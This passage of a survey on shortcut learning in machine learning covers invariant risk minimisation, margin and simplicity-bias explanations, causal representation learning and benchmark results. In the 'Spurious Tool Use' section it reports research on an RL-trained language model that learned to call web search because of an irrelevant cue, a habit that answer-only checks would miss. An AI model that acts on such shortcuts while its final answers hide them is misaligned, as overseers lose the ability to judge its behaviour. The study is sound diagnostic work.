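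*Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) proposes checking that at least one input feature carries at least 0.05 nats of information about the constructed environment (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The paper's own environments passed, with values between 0.396 and 0.626. But the check is unreliable, because it can reject environments that are useful for finding stable features. In Lin and colleagues' example, each colour and each shape is equally common in both environments, so neither feature alone carries any information about the environment. The true environments would therefore fail the check, even though they are the ones IRM needs.

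In *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery*, Matymov, Tran and Filippone (2025) create environments by transforming the data, and learn which transformations to use while training the model. On Colored MNIST, this raised IRM's accuracy from 66.8% to 72.3%, about the same as the 72.2% it reached with hand-picked environments in which colour disagreed with the label in 20% and 80% of cases. On Waterbirds, a version based on group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 87.8%, compared with 86.0% for ordinary group DRO, but both reached 78.0% with a smaller network.

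The largest gain was on rotated digits, where accuracy at the worst angle rose from 65.8% to 94.2%. Ordinary IRM had trained on only two angles, while the adaptive version learned to use all the angles in the test about equally often. Matymov and colleagues acknowledge that designers must still specify the family of transformations. For Colored MNIST, the transformations varied how strongly colour correlated with the label, so the designers already knew that colour was the shortcut.

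## Why networks learn shortcuts that the causal graph does not predict

A causal graph can show which features will stay predictive when circumstances change, but not which features a network will learn. What the network learns also depends on how large and simple each feature is, on the loss function and on the training algorithm. The clearest case is when a stable feature completely determines the label. Trained networks still use the shortcut then, even though it adds no information.

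### Shortcuts that the best predictor does not need

In the cows and camels example, ERM selected the background because a rule based on it made fewer errors than one based on shape. This explanation does not apply to CelebA, where the hair colour in the photograph determines the label. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) call hair colour a *perfect stable feature*. Once hair colour is known, gender gives no further information about the label, so the same predictor has the lowest risk in training and in every other environment.

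Puli and colleagues reproduce the failure with a linear model. The label $y$ is 1 or −1, and each input consists of 300 numbers. One is the label itself, the perfect stable feature. Another is $10z$, where the shortcut $z$ equals the label in 90% of training cases. The other 298 are random noise. The model fitted all 1,000 training examples, but even after 50,000 passes through them, its accuracy was below 40% on test data where $z$ matched the label in only 10% of cases. It was right on about 90% of new examples where the shortcut matched the label and about 30% of the others. If the shortcut matched the label in 90% of new cases, as in training, the model would be right about 84% of the time, while the stable feature alone would give 100%.

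### The preference for large margins

The *margin* of an example is $m = y f(x)$, which is positive when the prediction is correct. The cross-entropy loss on a single example, $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, never reaches zero, so training keeps increasing the margins even after every prediction is correct. If a linear model can separate the classes, its weights approach the direction of the *max-margin* solution, the shortest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1.

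A variant of the linear task shows why the shortest vector can rely on the shortcut. Suppose there are 1,000 examples and 900 noise variables, and the shortcut contradicts the label in only ten examples. A vector with a weight of 1 on the stable feature has length 1 and gives every example a margin of 1. A weight of 0.25 on the shortcut instead gives 990 examples a margin of 2.5 and the ten exceptions a margin of −2.5. Because each exception has distinctive noise, weights on the noise variables with a combined length of about 0.37 can raise the exceptions' margins by 3.5, and they rarely lower another margin by more than 1.5. The combined vector has a length of only about 0.45, but it misclassifies almost all new examples that contradict the shortcut.

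Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin solution relies more on the shortcut than on the stable feature if the shortcut is large enough and has few enough exceptions relative to the number of noise variables. This can happen even when the model has fewer parameters than training examples.

They propose making the margins equal. They prove that if the linear task has more examples than input variables, a classifier with the same margin on every training example uses only the stable feature. They test four loss functions that discourage very large margins. One of them, called *spectral decoupling* in earlier research, adds a multiple of $f(x)^2$ to the cross-entropy. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over two runs.

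| Method | Group labels used for tuning | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Yes | 72.8% | 70.8% | 60.1% |
| JTT | Yes | 75.2% | 71.7% | 69.9% |
| Spectral decoupling | Yes | 81.4% | 80.5% | 69.9% |
| ERM | No | 57.5% | 69.1% | 60.7% |
| JTT | No | 53.3% | 71.7% | 53.4% |
| Spectral decoupling | No | 70.3% | 78.7% | 67.8% |

All four losses did better than ERM on all three datasets, with or without group labels. The comparison with JTT is less certain, because "Just Train Twice" reports 86.7% on Waterbirds when group labels are used for tuning.

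Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argue that the preference for large margins is not the only major cause of shortcut learning. They analyse linear networks trained on clustered data with squared error, which penalises margins above 1 as well as below. If the cluster centres are perpendicular and one unit from the origin, and the data vary around them with variance 1, the direction of a cluster with a share $\pi$ of the data gets a weight of size $\pi/(1+\pi)$. This is 0.32 for a cluster with 47.5% of the data, where the shortcut might agree with the label, but only 0.02 for a cluster of exceptions with 2.5%. Without variation inside the clusters, both weights would be 1. The unequal weights do not contradict the theorem about equal margins, because no linear rule can give exactly equal margins to data that vary in every direction.

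### Geometric and statistical skews

A preference for large margins does not always lead to a shortcut. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) consider a task with only two inputs, a stable feature equal to the label and a shortcut equal to $B$ or $-B$. There is no noise to memorise, so any weight on the shortcut lowers the margin of examples where the shortcut disagrees with the label, and the max-margin solution gives it no weight. They identify two properties of real data that lead the max-margin solution to use the shortcut.

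They call one of these a *geometric skew*. When they classified MNIST digits by shape alone, the max-margin weight vector grew longer as they added examples, perhaps because larger samples contain more difficult digits. A shorter vector is possible if the model classifies most examples by the shortcut and uses shape mainly for the few exceptions. Let $r$ be the length needed to classify the exceptions by stable features, divided by the length needed to classify all examples that way. If the shortcut is 1 or −1, its weight $w_{\mathrm{sp}}$ in the max-margin solution satisfies

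$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{\mathrm{sp}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1$$

The weight is at least 0.6 when $r = 0.04$ and at most 0.11 when $r = 0.9$.

A *statistical skew* can make a model rely on the shortcut even when the max-margin solution does not. At the start of training, all examples have about the same loss, so they influence the updates about equally. If the shortcut agrees with the label in a share $p$ of cases, the first updates raise its weight in proportion to $2p - 1$. Later updates could remove this weight, but they shrink as the loss falls. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that, without a geometric skew, the shortcut's influence relative to the stable features declines only as $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is the training time. At that rate, the influence left at $t = 1{,}000$ would not halve until $t$ reached about a million.

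To isolate this effect in neural networks, they added a shortcut to images so that it agreed with the label in half of them and disagreed in the other half. They then duplicated the images where it agreed until these outnumbered the others by ten to one. The copies add no new points and so leave the geometry unchanged, but networks trained on the enlarged dataset relied more on the shortcut. This happened with both MNIST digits and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

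### Simplicity bias

An older explanation is *simplicity bias*, the tendency of networks trained by gradient descent to learn simple functions rather than complex ones. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tested it by joining pairs of images. One class combined a handwritten 0 with a photograph of a car, and the other combined a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to determine the label. Scrambling the photographs left the AUC at 1.00, while scrambling the digits reduced it to about 0.5, the level of random guessing.

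Puli and colleagues object that simplicity bias describes early training and does not explain why networks later fail to learn a more predictive feature. It also does not explain their linear example, where both features are equally simple.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish how well a feature predicts the label from how easily a model can extract it, which they call *availability*. They generated images containing a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the label. When the circle was larger, ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied on its colour more than the best possible classifier would, even if the square was the better predictor. In their experiments on artificial data, deeper networks were more biased towards the more available feature, while linear models had little bias.

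The training algorithm and the amount of data also affect whether a network relies on a shortcut. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compared Muon, a newer optimiser, with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates a model on small random batches. On digits with an added shortcut pixel, SGD did better when the pixel was faint and Muon did better when it was bright. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* found that, on a two-class version of Colored MNIST, smaller batches reduced reliance on colour and random noise in the images increased it.

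*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) compares learning to data compression, where a complex rule is worthwhile only if it saves more bits in encoding the labels than it takes to describe. If a rule based on shape takes 1,000 more bits to describe than one based on colour but saves 0.2 bits per label, it becomes the better choice after 5,000 examples. More data can therefore steer a network away from a simple shortcut, but can also lead it to learn a complex one. The paper's experiments on partly artificial data followed the predicted sequence.

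### A proof for a nonlinear network

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that a network with one hidden layer learns a simple shortcut first. Each input is a list of $d$ values, all 1 or −1. The label is 1 if the first two values differ and −1 if they are equal, which is the exclusive or (XOR) function. Neither of these values predicts the label on its own. The third value is the shortcut, which matches the label in all but a fraction $\lambda$ of cases. The remaining values are noise. Every training step uses new examples, so the network cannot memorise any.

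In a very short first phase, each hidden unit's shortcut weight takes the same sign as the unit's output weight. The shortcut weights then grow exponentially, and the network soon makes nearly all its predictions from the shortcut. The XOR weights grow too, but start far behind. During the final phase, which takes up most of training, examples that fit the shortcut have large margins and contribute little to the updates. The shortcut weights grow more slowly, and the XOR weights almost stop growing.

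As $d$ increases, accuracy approaches 100% on examples that fit the shortcut and 0% on the exceptions, even with enough data to learn XOR if there were no shortcut. However, the proof covers a limited training time and requires $\lambda$ to be much smaller than $1/\log d$, so the exceptions must become rarer as the inputs get longer.

If $\lambda$ stays constant, simulations suggest that the network can learn XOR later. The shortcut weights grow too large and then shrink, which allows some hidden units to learn XOR while others keep the shortcut. In a simplified model with one hidden unit, the XOR weight grows at the rate

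$$2\lambda(1-\lambda)\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

This is 0.40 when 10% of examples are exceptions and 0.09 when 1% are. The result supports JTT's assumption that networks learn shortcuts first, but LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that stopping the first network's training too early would make its errors unreliable for identifying the exceptions.

### When a perfect fit rules out invariance

Environment labels may not solve the problem if the model is large enough to *interpolate*, that is, to fit every training example. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, study a linear model with two environments and inputs of the form

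$$x = y\,(\mu_c + \theta\mu_s) + \text{noise}$$

The vector $\mu_c$ is the stable signal and $\mu_s$ is the shortcut. The shortcut's strength, $\theta$, is 1 in one environment and might be 0 in the other. An invariant classifier must give no weight to the direction $\mu_s$.

When the inputs have far more dimensions than there are examples, a model can learn about the two signals only through a weighted sum of the training examples, $\sum_i \beta_i y_i x_i$. Because the signals are weak compared with the noise, and the noise in different examples is nearly perpendicular, fitting an example generally requires a positive weight $\beta_i$. Every example from the environment with $\theta = 1$ contains the shortcut, so these positive weights add up to reliance on $\mu_s$, and examples with $\theta = 0$ cannot cancel that reliance.

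Wald and colleagues prove that in some such settings, any learning method that separates the training data with a nonzero margin will almost certainly have an error rate of at least 50% for some $\theta$ between −1 and 1. An invariant classifier that fits the training data exists, but no method can reliably find it from the data.

A method that does not interpolate can succeed in the same setting. It trains one classifier per environment on half of the data, then uses the other half to find an invariant combination of their outputs. The second step sets only two weights, which is too few to fit every example.

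In simulations, IRMv1, V-REx and three other methods improved on ERM when the inputs had few dimensions. They lost this advantage as the number of dimensions grew and they began to interpolate, and IRM became almost identical to ERM. On Waterbirds, Wald and colleagues penalised the difference between a linear classifier's false negative rates on land and water backgrounds. The penalty stopped working at about 1,000 input features, when the classifier began to interpolate. With the two-step method, the penalty still reduced the difference by an average of 20%.

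One difficulty with IRM in large networks is that the IRMv1 penalty nearly vanishes once a model fits all its training examples. Wald and colleagues also prove that, for linear models on separable data, IRMv1 with a very small penalty on weight size approaches the max-margin classifier for the pooled data. Ordinary training approaches the same classifier, so adding environment labels and an IRMv1 penalty may leave the model's reliance on the shortcut unchanged. They believe their impossibility result extends to nonlinear models but have not proved it. They recommend enforcing invariance on data the model has not already fitted.

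### How the causal and optimisation accounts fit together

One reply to these results is that the causal graph determines when relying on a feature does harm, while training dynamics determine whether the model relies on it. Lin and colleagues' mirror-image datasets support this, since ERM relied mainly on colour in both but did badly only where colour was the shortcut. In Hermann and colleagues' images, enlarging the circle changed what the network relied on without changing how either shape was related to the label.

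Changes to the training algorithm also depend on causal assumptions. Equalising the margins favours a feature that fits every example, so it helps only if the stable feature fits every example. In the original Colored MNIST, the stable feature is digit shape, which doesn't fit every example because some labels are wrong. Avoiding colour there therefore requires information about environments or causes.

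Even with this information, the form of the penalty matters. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (Wang, He and Cui, 2026) predicts that penalties that behave like the square of a model's weights near zero can remove a shortcut completely at some finite strength, while fourth-power penalties only shrink it. The paper's experiments with small models, including one based on MNIST, agreed with this prediction.

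The two accounts overlap somewhat, because relying on a shortcut can reduce accuracy even if the environment never changes. In Puli and colleagues' linear example, it lowered accuracy from 100% to about 84% on data like the training data. An ordinary held-out test could detect this loss, but would greatly underestimate the loss in an environment where the shortcut usually contradicts the label.

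## Whether learned features can be variables in a causal graph

A causal graph makes sense only if someone could, at least in principle, set each of its variables separately. The features that a network learns often fail this requirement because they are all functions of the same input, so changing the input to alter one feature usually alters others. Researchers have proved that separately settable variables can be recovered under strong assumptions, but the methods have done badly on real data where the right answer is known. Researchers can more easily test whether a feature affects a model's predictions, by editing the input, but such edits cannot establish whether the feature affects the label.

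### Features that mix a stable variable with a shortcut

Some quantities can be measured but not set independently of others. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, give the example of a circuit with one resistor. Sensors can measure its temperature, resistance, current and voltage. But the temperature determines the resistance, and the voltage equals the current times the resistance, so only two of the four can vary freely.

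Learned features can be entangled in a similar way. Let $C$ be a stable variable, such as an animal's shape, and $S$ a shortcut, such as the greenness of the background. Suppose that a network has learned two features:

$$X_1 = C + S, \qquad X_2 = C - S$$

$C$ and $S$ can be recovered exactly from $X_1$ and $X_2$, since $C = (X_1 + X_2)/2$ and $S = (X_1 - X_2)/2$. But raising $X_1$ by 1 with $X_2$ fixed raises both $C$ and $S$ by one half.

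Now let the label be $Y = C$ plus some noise. Raising $X_1$ by 1 raises $Y$ by 1 if only $C$ changes, by one half if $X_2$ is held fixed, and not at all if only $S$ changes. So $P(Y \mid do(X_1 = x))$ has no definite value until we specify how $X_1$ changes. Features of a real photograph can be changed in many more ways. For example, a feature that responds to green would increase if the photographer moved to a meadow, adjusted the colour balance or painted the cow green.

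A researcher can also overwrite $X_1$ inside the network. This intervention is well defined, but it does not change the animal in front of the camera, so it cannot change the label. Even its effect on the network's output is easy to misread. Suppose the output is $(X_1 + X_2)/2$, which equals $C$ and does not depend on the shortcut. Setting $X_1$ to zero changes the output to $(C - S)/2$, which depends on the shortcut.

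Features can be useful for prediction without being variables in a causal graph. For example, IRM can learn to add $X_1$ and $X_2$ to obtain $C$. But invariant causal prediction can only choose among the columns it receives, so it would generally return neither feature if the relation between $S$ and the label varied.

### What causal representation learning needs

*Causal representation learning* tries to recover $C$ and $S$ themselves. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, describe the input as an unknown mixture of hidden causal variables:

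$$X = G(V_1, \dots, V_n)$$

The aim is to find variables that can be intervened on separately, as objects in a scene can. For example, a fork and a knife usually appear together, but a good representation might still encode them as separate variables.

Data from a single distribution are not enough, because infinitely many sets of variables would explain them equally well. Suppose that $C$ and $S$ are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1. Then $X_1$ and $X_2$ are also independent and Gaussian, each with variance 2, so the data fit both pairs equally well. If the variance of $S$ rises to 4 in a second environment, $X_1$ and $X_2$ have a covariance of $1 - 4 = -3$ there, while $C$ and $S$ are still uncorrelated. Apart from their order and scale, $C$ and $S$ are the only pair of weighted sums of the features that are uncorrelated in both environments, so a method that looks for independent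 variables could find them.

Shortcuts, however, correlate with stable features, so independence is usually the wrong assumption. Schölkopf and colleagues instead rely on the hypothesis that a change in circumstances tends to affect only a few causal mechanisms. When a finger pushes a cube, the positions of two objects change, but the values of many pixels change too. A representation in which few things change at once is therefore more likely to match the causal variables. The variables a method can recover still depend on which interventions the data contain, much as IRM depends on how its environments differ.

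Theorists call the hidden variables *identifiable* if the data determine them up to some harmless ambiguity. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) describes several versions of this. In the strongest, each learned coordinate is an invertible function of exactly one true variable, in an unknown order. A weaker version recovers only blocks of variables, which could be enough to avoid shortcuts if one block contained all the shortcut features and another all the stable ones. Recovering the variables up to a linear mixture would not be enough, because $X_1$ and $X_2$ are already a linear mixture of $C$ and $S$.

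Recent theorems establish the stronger forms under demanding conditions. *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025) proves that, for a linear model with $d$ hidden variables, infinite data from at least $d$ suitable environments determine the variables and their graph up to a limited ambiguity. *TRACE* (2026) considers variables that change over time. Its theorem requires each variable's dependence on the previous state to vary enough between domains, and the hidden variables to be fully recoverable from the input. A photograph of an animal half hidden behind a tree may not allow full recovery.

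### Tests on a real optical system

Researchers can rarely check causal representation learning methods on real data, because they do not know the true variables. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, avoided this problem by using a light tunnel, which is a box containing a coloured lamp at one end, a camera and two rotating polarising filters. Apart from noise, the images depend only on five settings: the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the two filters. A network trained with the true settings could reliably recover all five from the images, so the images contain enough information to identify them.

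None of the three methods tested, all published between 2022 and 2024, consistently recovered the settings. One method received 60,000 images from six environments, including one for an intervention on each setting. For this method, the average correlation between the true variables and the best-matching learned ones was 0.285 on the real images and 0.891 on images from a noise-free simulator. The graphs it returned for the real data also differed greatly between training runs. The simulator differed mainly in lacking noise, so noise probably caused the method's failure on the real images.

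Another method, which combined the images with sensor readings, recovered the colours but not the filter angles, even though the sensors measured the angles almost perfectly. The third method failed on both real and simulated data, so real-world noise cannot be the only obstacle. Gamella and colleagues themselves chose the causal relations among the five settings, so the experiment tested only how settings turn into images. Discovering natural causal relations would presumably be harder.

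Later work still uses artificial data to check whether a method recovers the true variables. *Learning Latent Dynamical Causal Processes for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction* (2026) studies how living cells respond, but it runs this check on Causal3DIdent, a set of computer-generated images. It reports strong agreement between the recovered and true variables.

High scores on such tests can be misleading. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues applied the usual metrics to representations with known faults, and the correlation score used in the light-tunnel study reached 0.97 for mixed representations when the true variables were strongly correlated. In the two-feature example, if $C$ and $S$ have equal variances and are independent, the mixture $C + S$ has a correlation of 0.71 with $C$. If $C$ and $S$ have a correlation of 0.9, this rises to 0.97, although the mixture still weights both variables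 equally. Shortcut learning involves this kind of correlation. Another common metric, the share of variance that a linear model can explain, cannot distinguish mixed variables from separate ones.

### Causes of the prediction and causes of the label

"Causal feature" can mean a feature that causes the label or one that causes the model's prediction. For example, the grass in a photograph can affect the prediction without affecting the label. The term "confounder" is similarly ambiguous.

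Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective*, conflate the two meanings. They define causal features as those causally related to the true label, but look for them by setting one unit of the model's last layer to zero at a time and observing how the model's output changes. In a model that relies on a shortcut, the shortcut's unit would score highly. Their method also gives more weight to groups of examples that an earlier model misclassified, much as JTT does. Any ability to tell shortcuts from stable features must come from this reweighting, which needs an assumption that pooled data cannot justify, by Lin and colleagues' impossibility theorem.

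*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) distinguishes a correlation in the data from the model's use of it. The system asks a language model to propose surface patterns in a text dataset, each written as a short program that returns true or false. It keeps patterns that correlate with a label in two separate parts of the data, then checks whether the classifier predicts that label too often on examples that contain the pattern but have a different correct label. For the patterns that remain, GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, and another language model checks the result. A pattern counts as a cause of the prediction if removing it significantly lowers the probability of the associated label, by more than three percentage points on average.

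They tested ten patterns from MNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs, on two language models. BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa six. Three patterns associated with contradiction affected BERT but not RoBERTa, although both were trained on the same data. The one pattern that neither model used was among the strongest correlations. When the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second "never" or "no", the odds of a contradiction were ten times higher, but removing the pattern had no reliable effect.

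On two sets of film reviews, the system found words that strongly predicted sentiment, but none of the 13 it could test affected BERT's predictions. BERT may still have used sentiment words, because the edits had to preserve the sentiment. A rewrite might replace one word of praise with another, and a model that treated both as positive would make the same prediction.

The edits therefore depend on a prior judgement about the label. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 preserved the label. Ravuru and Srivastava also acknowledge that an edit cannot hold every other property of a text fixed, and that their system often removes several patterns together. When it does, the measured change is an upper limit on the effect of any single pattern.

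Knowing which patterns a model uses can still help correct it. On CivilComments, researchers used the patterns to define groups and retrained BERT's last layer on balanced data. Worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, about the same as the 70.1% that earlier researchers reached with hand-labelled groups.

### A shortcut in the choice of tools

The same kind of test works for decisions other than the final answer. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2.5-7B, a language model that could search the web or run Python code. They trained it by reinforcement learning on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems, rewarding correct final answers. Search usually helps with the factual questions and Python with the mathematics. In each training run, they added a cue to every factual question, such as a line that looked like a web-index label. They then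 gave the model mathematics problems, from sets such as DeepMath and GSM8K, with and without the cue.

| Cue | Test set | Search rate with cue | Search rate without | Accuracy with cue | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | DeepMath | 22.6% | 2.7% | 53.4% | 54.0% |
| Web-index label | GSM8K | 40.1% | 0.9% | 83.0% | 84.4% |
| "Reference" tag | DeepMath | 9.5% | 1.8% | 56.4% | 57.8% |
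| "Reference" tag | GSM8K | 21.3% | 1.2% | 86.4% | 89.2% |
| Answer-format instruction | DeepMath | 23.4% | 1.7% | 48.8% | 57.4% |
| Answer-format instruction | GSM8K | 9.5% | 0.0% | 81.6% | 93.4% |

The problems were otherwise identical, so the cue caused the extra searches. For models trained without cues, adding one changed the search rate by less than two points. With the web-index label, the search rate on GSM8K rose by 39.2 points while accuracy fell by only 1.4, so checking only the final answers would probably not have revealed the shortcut.

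Adding cues that suggested programming to the mathematics problems in training caused little extra use of Python on factual questions. Yang and colleagues attribute this to competence. During training, accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but hardly changed on mathematics, so the model had no successful habit for a cue to trigger. Competence was not sufficient, however, because attaching the programming cues to factual questions raised the search rate on mathematics by at most 3.5 points. This suggests that the cue's meaning also has to fit the tool. With only two tasks, other differences between them could also explain the result.

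The effect also depended on the strength of the correlation. With the answer-format instruction, searches on DeepMath rose by 21.7 points when every training example with the cue was a factual question, by 11.7 points when 80% were, and not at all when 70% were. Yang and colleagues ran each condition only once, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

To remove the shortcut, the researchers penalised every tool call that another language model judged unnecessary. The search rate on mathematics problems with the cue fell to 0.3% or less, and accuracy did not fall. The experiment shows that the cue caused searches, but the information that the mathematics problems did not require a search came from the judge and the task design.

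### Words as features

Words are closer to proper causal variables than a network's internal features are, because a writer can often change one word without changing the rest. But even a word's correlation with the label is not a reliable guide to its influence on the label. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, shows this with a small grammar for sentences such as "the pizza was delicious". Each sentence has a food, a verb that may be negated, and an adjective, and only the verb and the adjective determine the sentiment.

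Suppose that the grammar generates positive sentences about pizza and negative sentences about sushi with probability $(1+\alpha)/4$ each, and the two other combinations with probability $(1-\alpha)/4$ each. Then

$$P(\text{positive} \mid \text{pizza}) = \frac{1+\alpha}{2}$$

With $\alpha = 0.64$, 82% of the sentences about pizza are positive. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" never changes the sentiment, so the word correlates with the label without affecting it.

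Negation shows the reverse, where a word affects the sentiment without correlating with it. Let $\beta_+$ be the share of positive sentences that use a plain verb with a positive adjective ("was delicious"); the rest use a negated verb with a negative adjective ("wasn't disappointing"). Let $\beta_-$ be the share of negative sentences that use a plain verb with a negative adjective ("was disappointing"); the rest use a negated verb with a positive adjective ("wasn't delicious"). If both shares are one half, "wasn't" is equally common in positive and negative sentences, and so is "delicious". Neither word then correlates with the sentiment, but changing "wasn't" to "was" or "delicious" to "disappointing" always reverses it.

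Eisenstein was responding to Gardner and colleagues, who had proposed that any correlation between a single word and the label should count as spurious. In his grammar, every word is uncorrelated with the sentiment only when $\alpha = 0$ and both shares are one half. Real text will almost never be so balanced, so he concludes that researchers need to know about the task to decide which correlations are a threat.

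*Towards Formalizing Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Hamman and colleagues, 2025) divides the information that two features provide about the label into three kinds: information from one feature alone, information available from either, and information available only from both together. In the balanced grammar, the verb and adjective provide information about the label only when taken together. The decomposition describes the data precisely but does not determine the causal graph.

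### Necessary and sufficient features

Earlier work by Joshi and colleagues on irrelevant and context-dependent features uses two causal quantities to tell them apart. Let $W$ be a feature of a text, such as whether it contains "not", and let $Y_{W=w}$ be the label the text would have if $W$ were set to $w$. For a feature value $w$ and a label $y$, the *probability of necessity* and the *probability of sufficiency* are

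$$\mathrm{PN} = P(Y_{W \neq w} \neq y \mid W = w,\, Y = y)$$

$$\mathrm{PS} = P(Y_{W = w} = y \mid W \neq w,\, Y \neq y)$$

averaged over the rest of the text. PN measures how often removing the feature would change the label, and PS how often adding it would produce the label. The title "Titanic" in a film review has low values of both. The word "not" has a high PN, since removing it from "not good" reverses the sentiment. It is a cause of the label, but a model that predicts a negative review whenever it sees "not" will fail on "not bad".

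Joshi and colleagues call a feature spurious to the degree that its PS falls short of 1. This definition does not quite capture the problem with "not". In Eisenstein's balanced grammar, adding "wasn't" to a positive sentence with a plain verb always makes it negative, so the word has a PS of 1 and does not count as spurious, even though half the sentences that contain it are positive. PS measures the effect of adding the word to sentences that lack it, so it can be high even when the word is an unreliable guide to the label in sentences that contain it.

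The distinction does help explain their experiments on MNLI. They added two exclamation marks, mostly to examples with one label, as an irrelevant feature and used word overlap as a necessary one. When most words of the second sentence also appear in the first, the second often follows from the first, and replacing the shared words usually changes that.

They removed each feature from the representation of RoBERTa-large by repeatedly deleting the directions from which a linear classifier could predict it. Removing the punctuation feature had little effect on accuracy, but removing word overlap greatly reduced accuracy on high-overlap pairs whose second sentence did not follow from the first. The representation apparently combined overlap with other information that the model needed, as $X_1$ combines $C$ with $S$. Similarly, accuracy on MNLI fell by about 15 points when Ravuru and Srivastava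 erased the directions for their verified patterns from BERT.

Balancing the training data also had different effects for the two features. Joshi and colleagues made the labels equally common with and without each feature, then trained on one group and tested on the other. Accuracy was similar in both groups for punctuation, but models trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap pairs, probably because the low-overlap pairs require different knowledge, such as the fact that northern Canada is cold.

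Necessary features are also hard to test. Checking whether a model relies only on overlap requires pairs with high overlap but a different label, and these inevitably differ in some other way too. RoBERTa-large was right on 93.6% of such pairs from MNLI but only 56.2% of those from HANS, a test set built for this purpose. The HANS pairs involve constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as certain uses of the passive, so the model's lower score on HANS is not entirely due to the shortcut.

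### What researchers mean by "spurious"

Many researchers do not define spurious correlations causally. Bell and Wang reviewed 200 papers on spurious correlations and analysed 65 of them in depth. They found four common reasons for calling a correlation spurious: it is irrelevant to the task, it does not generalise to new data, a human would not use it, or it causes harm. They do not regard the list as complete.

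Each reason for calling a correlation spurious depends on a choice by the researcher. In ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, a picture of an angler holding a fish has the label "tench". The angler is irrelevant only because the list of labels includes "tench" but not "angler". Almost any correlation fails on some data, so whether it generalises depends on which new data matter to the researcher. The reasons can also conflict. A program that screens job applications as human recruiters do is human-like, but it may be harmful because it may reproduce their prejudices. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness mostly reflects what developers and users expect, and is rarely a property of the data.

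This is a convincing account of how researchers use the word, and a causal graph cannot settle most of these choices. Whether a hiring model may use gender, for example, is a moral and legal question. But a causal definition is still necessary for predicting what will happen when conditions change. In an example from Schölkopf and colleagues, the number of storks is a reasonable predictor of birth rates in Europe, but if conservationists doubled the number of storks, the predicted birth rate would rise but the actual rate would not. This follows from the absence of a causal link between storks and births, and not from relevance or human-likeness.

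Eisenstein adds that non-causal features are less likely to be robust, because a change of setting usually affects only a few mechanisms. In language, how often people say something varies more across settings than what the words mean. A new group of reviewers may dislike pizza, but they will probably still use "delicious" as praise.

This is only a tendency, and Bell and Wang give a counterexample. The moon's phase affects both the tides and the brightness of the night, so brightness can help predict the tides although it does not cause them. The correlation has lasted as long as there have been tides. Even so, the causal graph shows that a new street lamp would break it by brightening the night without changing the tide.

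## Tests of causal and invariant predictors on real data

Predictors restricted to features believed to be causal, or trained to be invariant, have rarely done better in new environments than ordinary predictors that use all available features. Researchers disagree about why. The chosen features may not have been the true causes, hidden variables may have shifted, or the shortcuts may still have worked in the new environments.

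### DomainBed

Before 2020, each new method for training across environments came with its own datasets, network architectures and rules for choosing settings, so nobody could compare the methods fairly. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested them under the same conditions in DomainBed, a suite of seven image datasets that includes Colored MNIST and the camera-trap photographs from the American Southwest. Carefully tuned ERM had a higher average accuracy than the best previously published results, and no specialised method, including IRM and REx, consistently beat it.

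Designers cannot tune a model on an environment they have not seen, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommended that anyone who proposes a method also specify how to choose among the trained models.

DomainBed provides weaker evidence about shortcuts than about performance in new environments in general. According to *Spawrious* (2023), a later benchmark, DomainBed's datasets other than Colored MNIST do not focus on spurious correlations. They test, for example, whether a model trained on photographs and paintings can classify sketches. *OoD Bench* (2022) had already called this kind of change diversity shift and distinguished it from changes in the correlation between a feature and the label.

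*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports tests of domain generalisation methods on medical data with artificial shortcuts. These methods clearly beat ERM only when the shortcut was so strong that ERM relied on it completely and did worse than chance once the shortcut's link to the label reversed. Even then, they did much worse than ERM trained on data without the shortcut.

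Scores on such benchmarks have since risen a great deal because researchers now start from networks pretrained on huge collections of web data. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether the methods for training across environments have also improved.

### Sixteen tasks with named features

Photographs are a poor test of the causal hypothesis because nobody can list which of their features cause the label. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, instead used tables with named columns for 16 classification tasks about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task has a natural division into domains.

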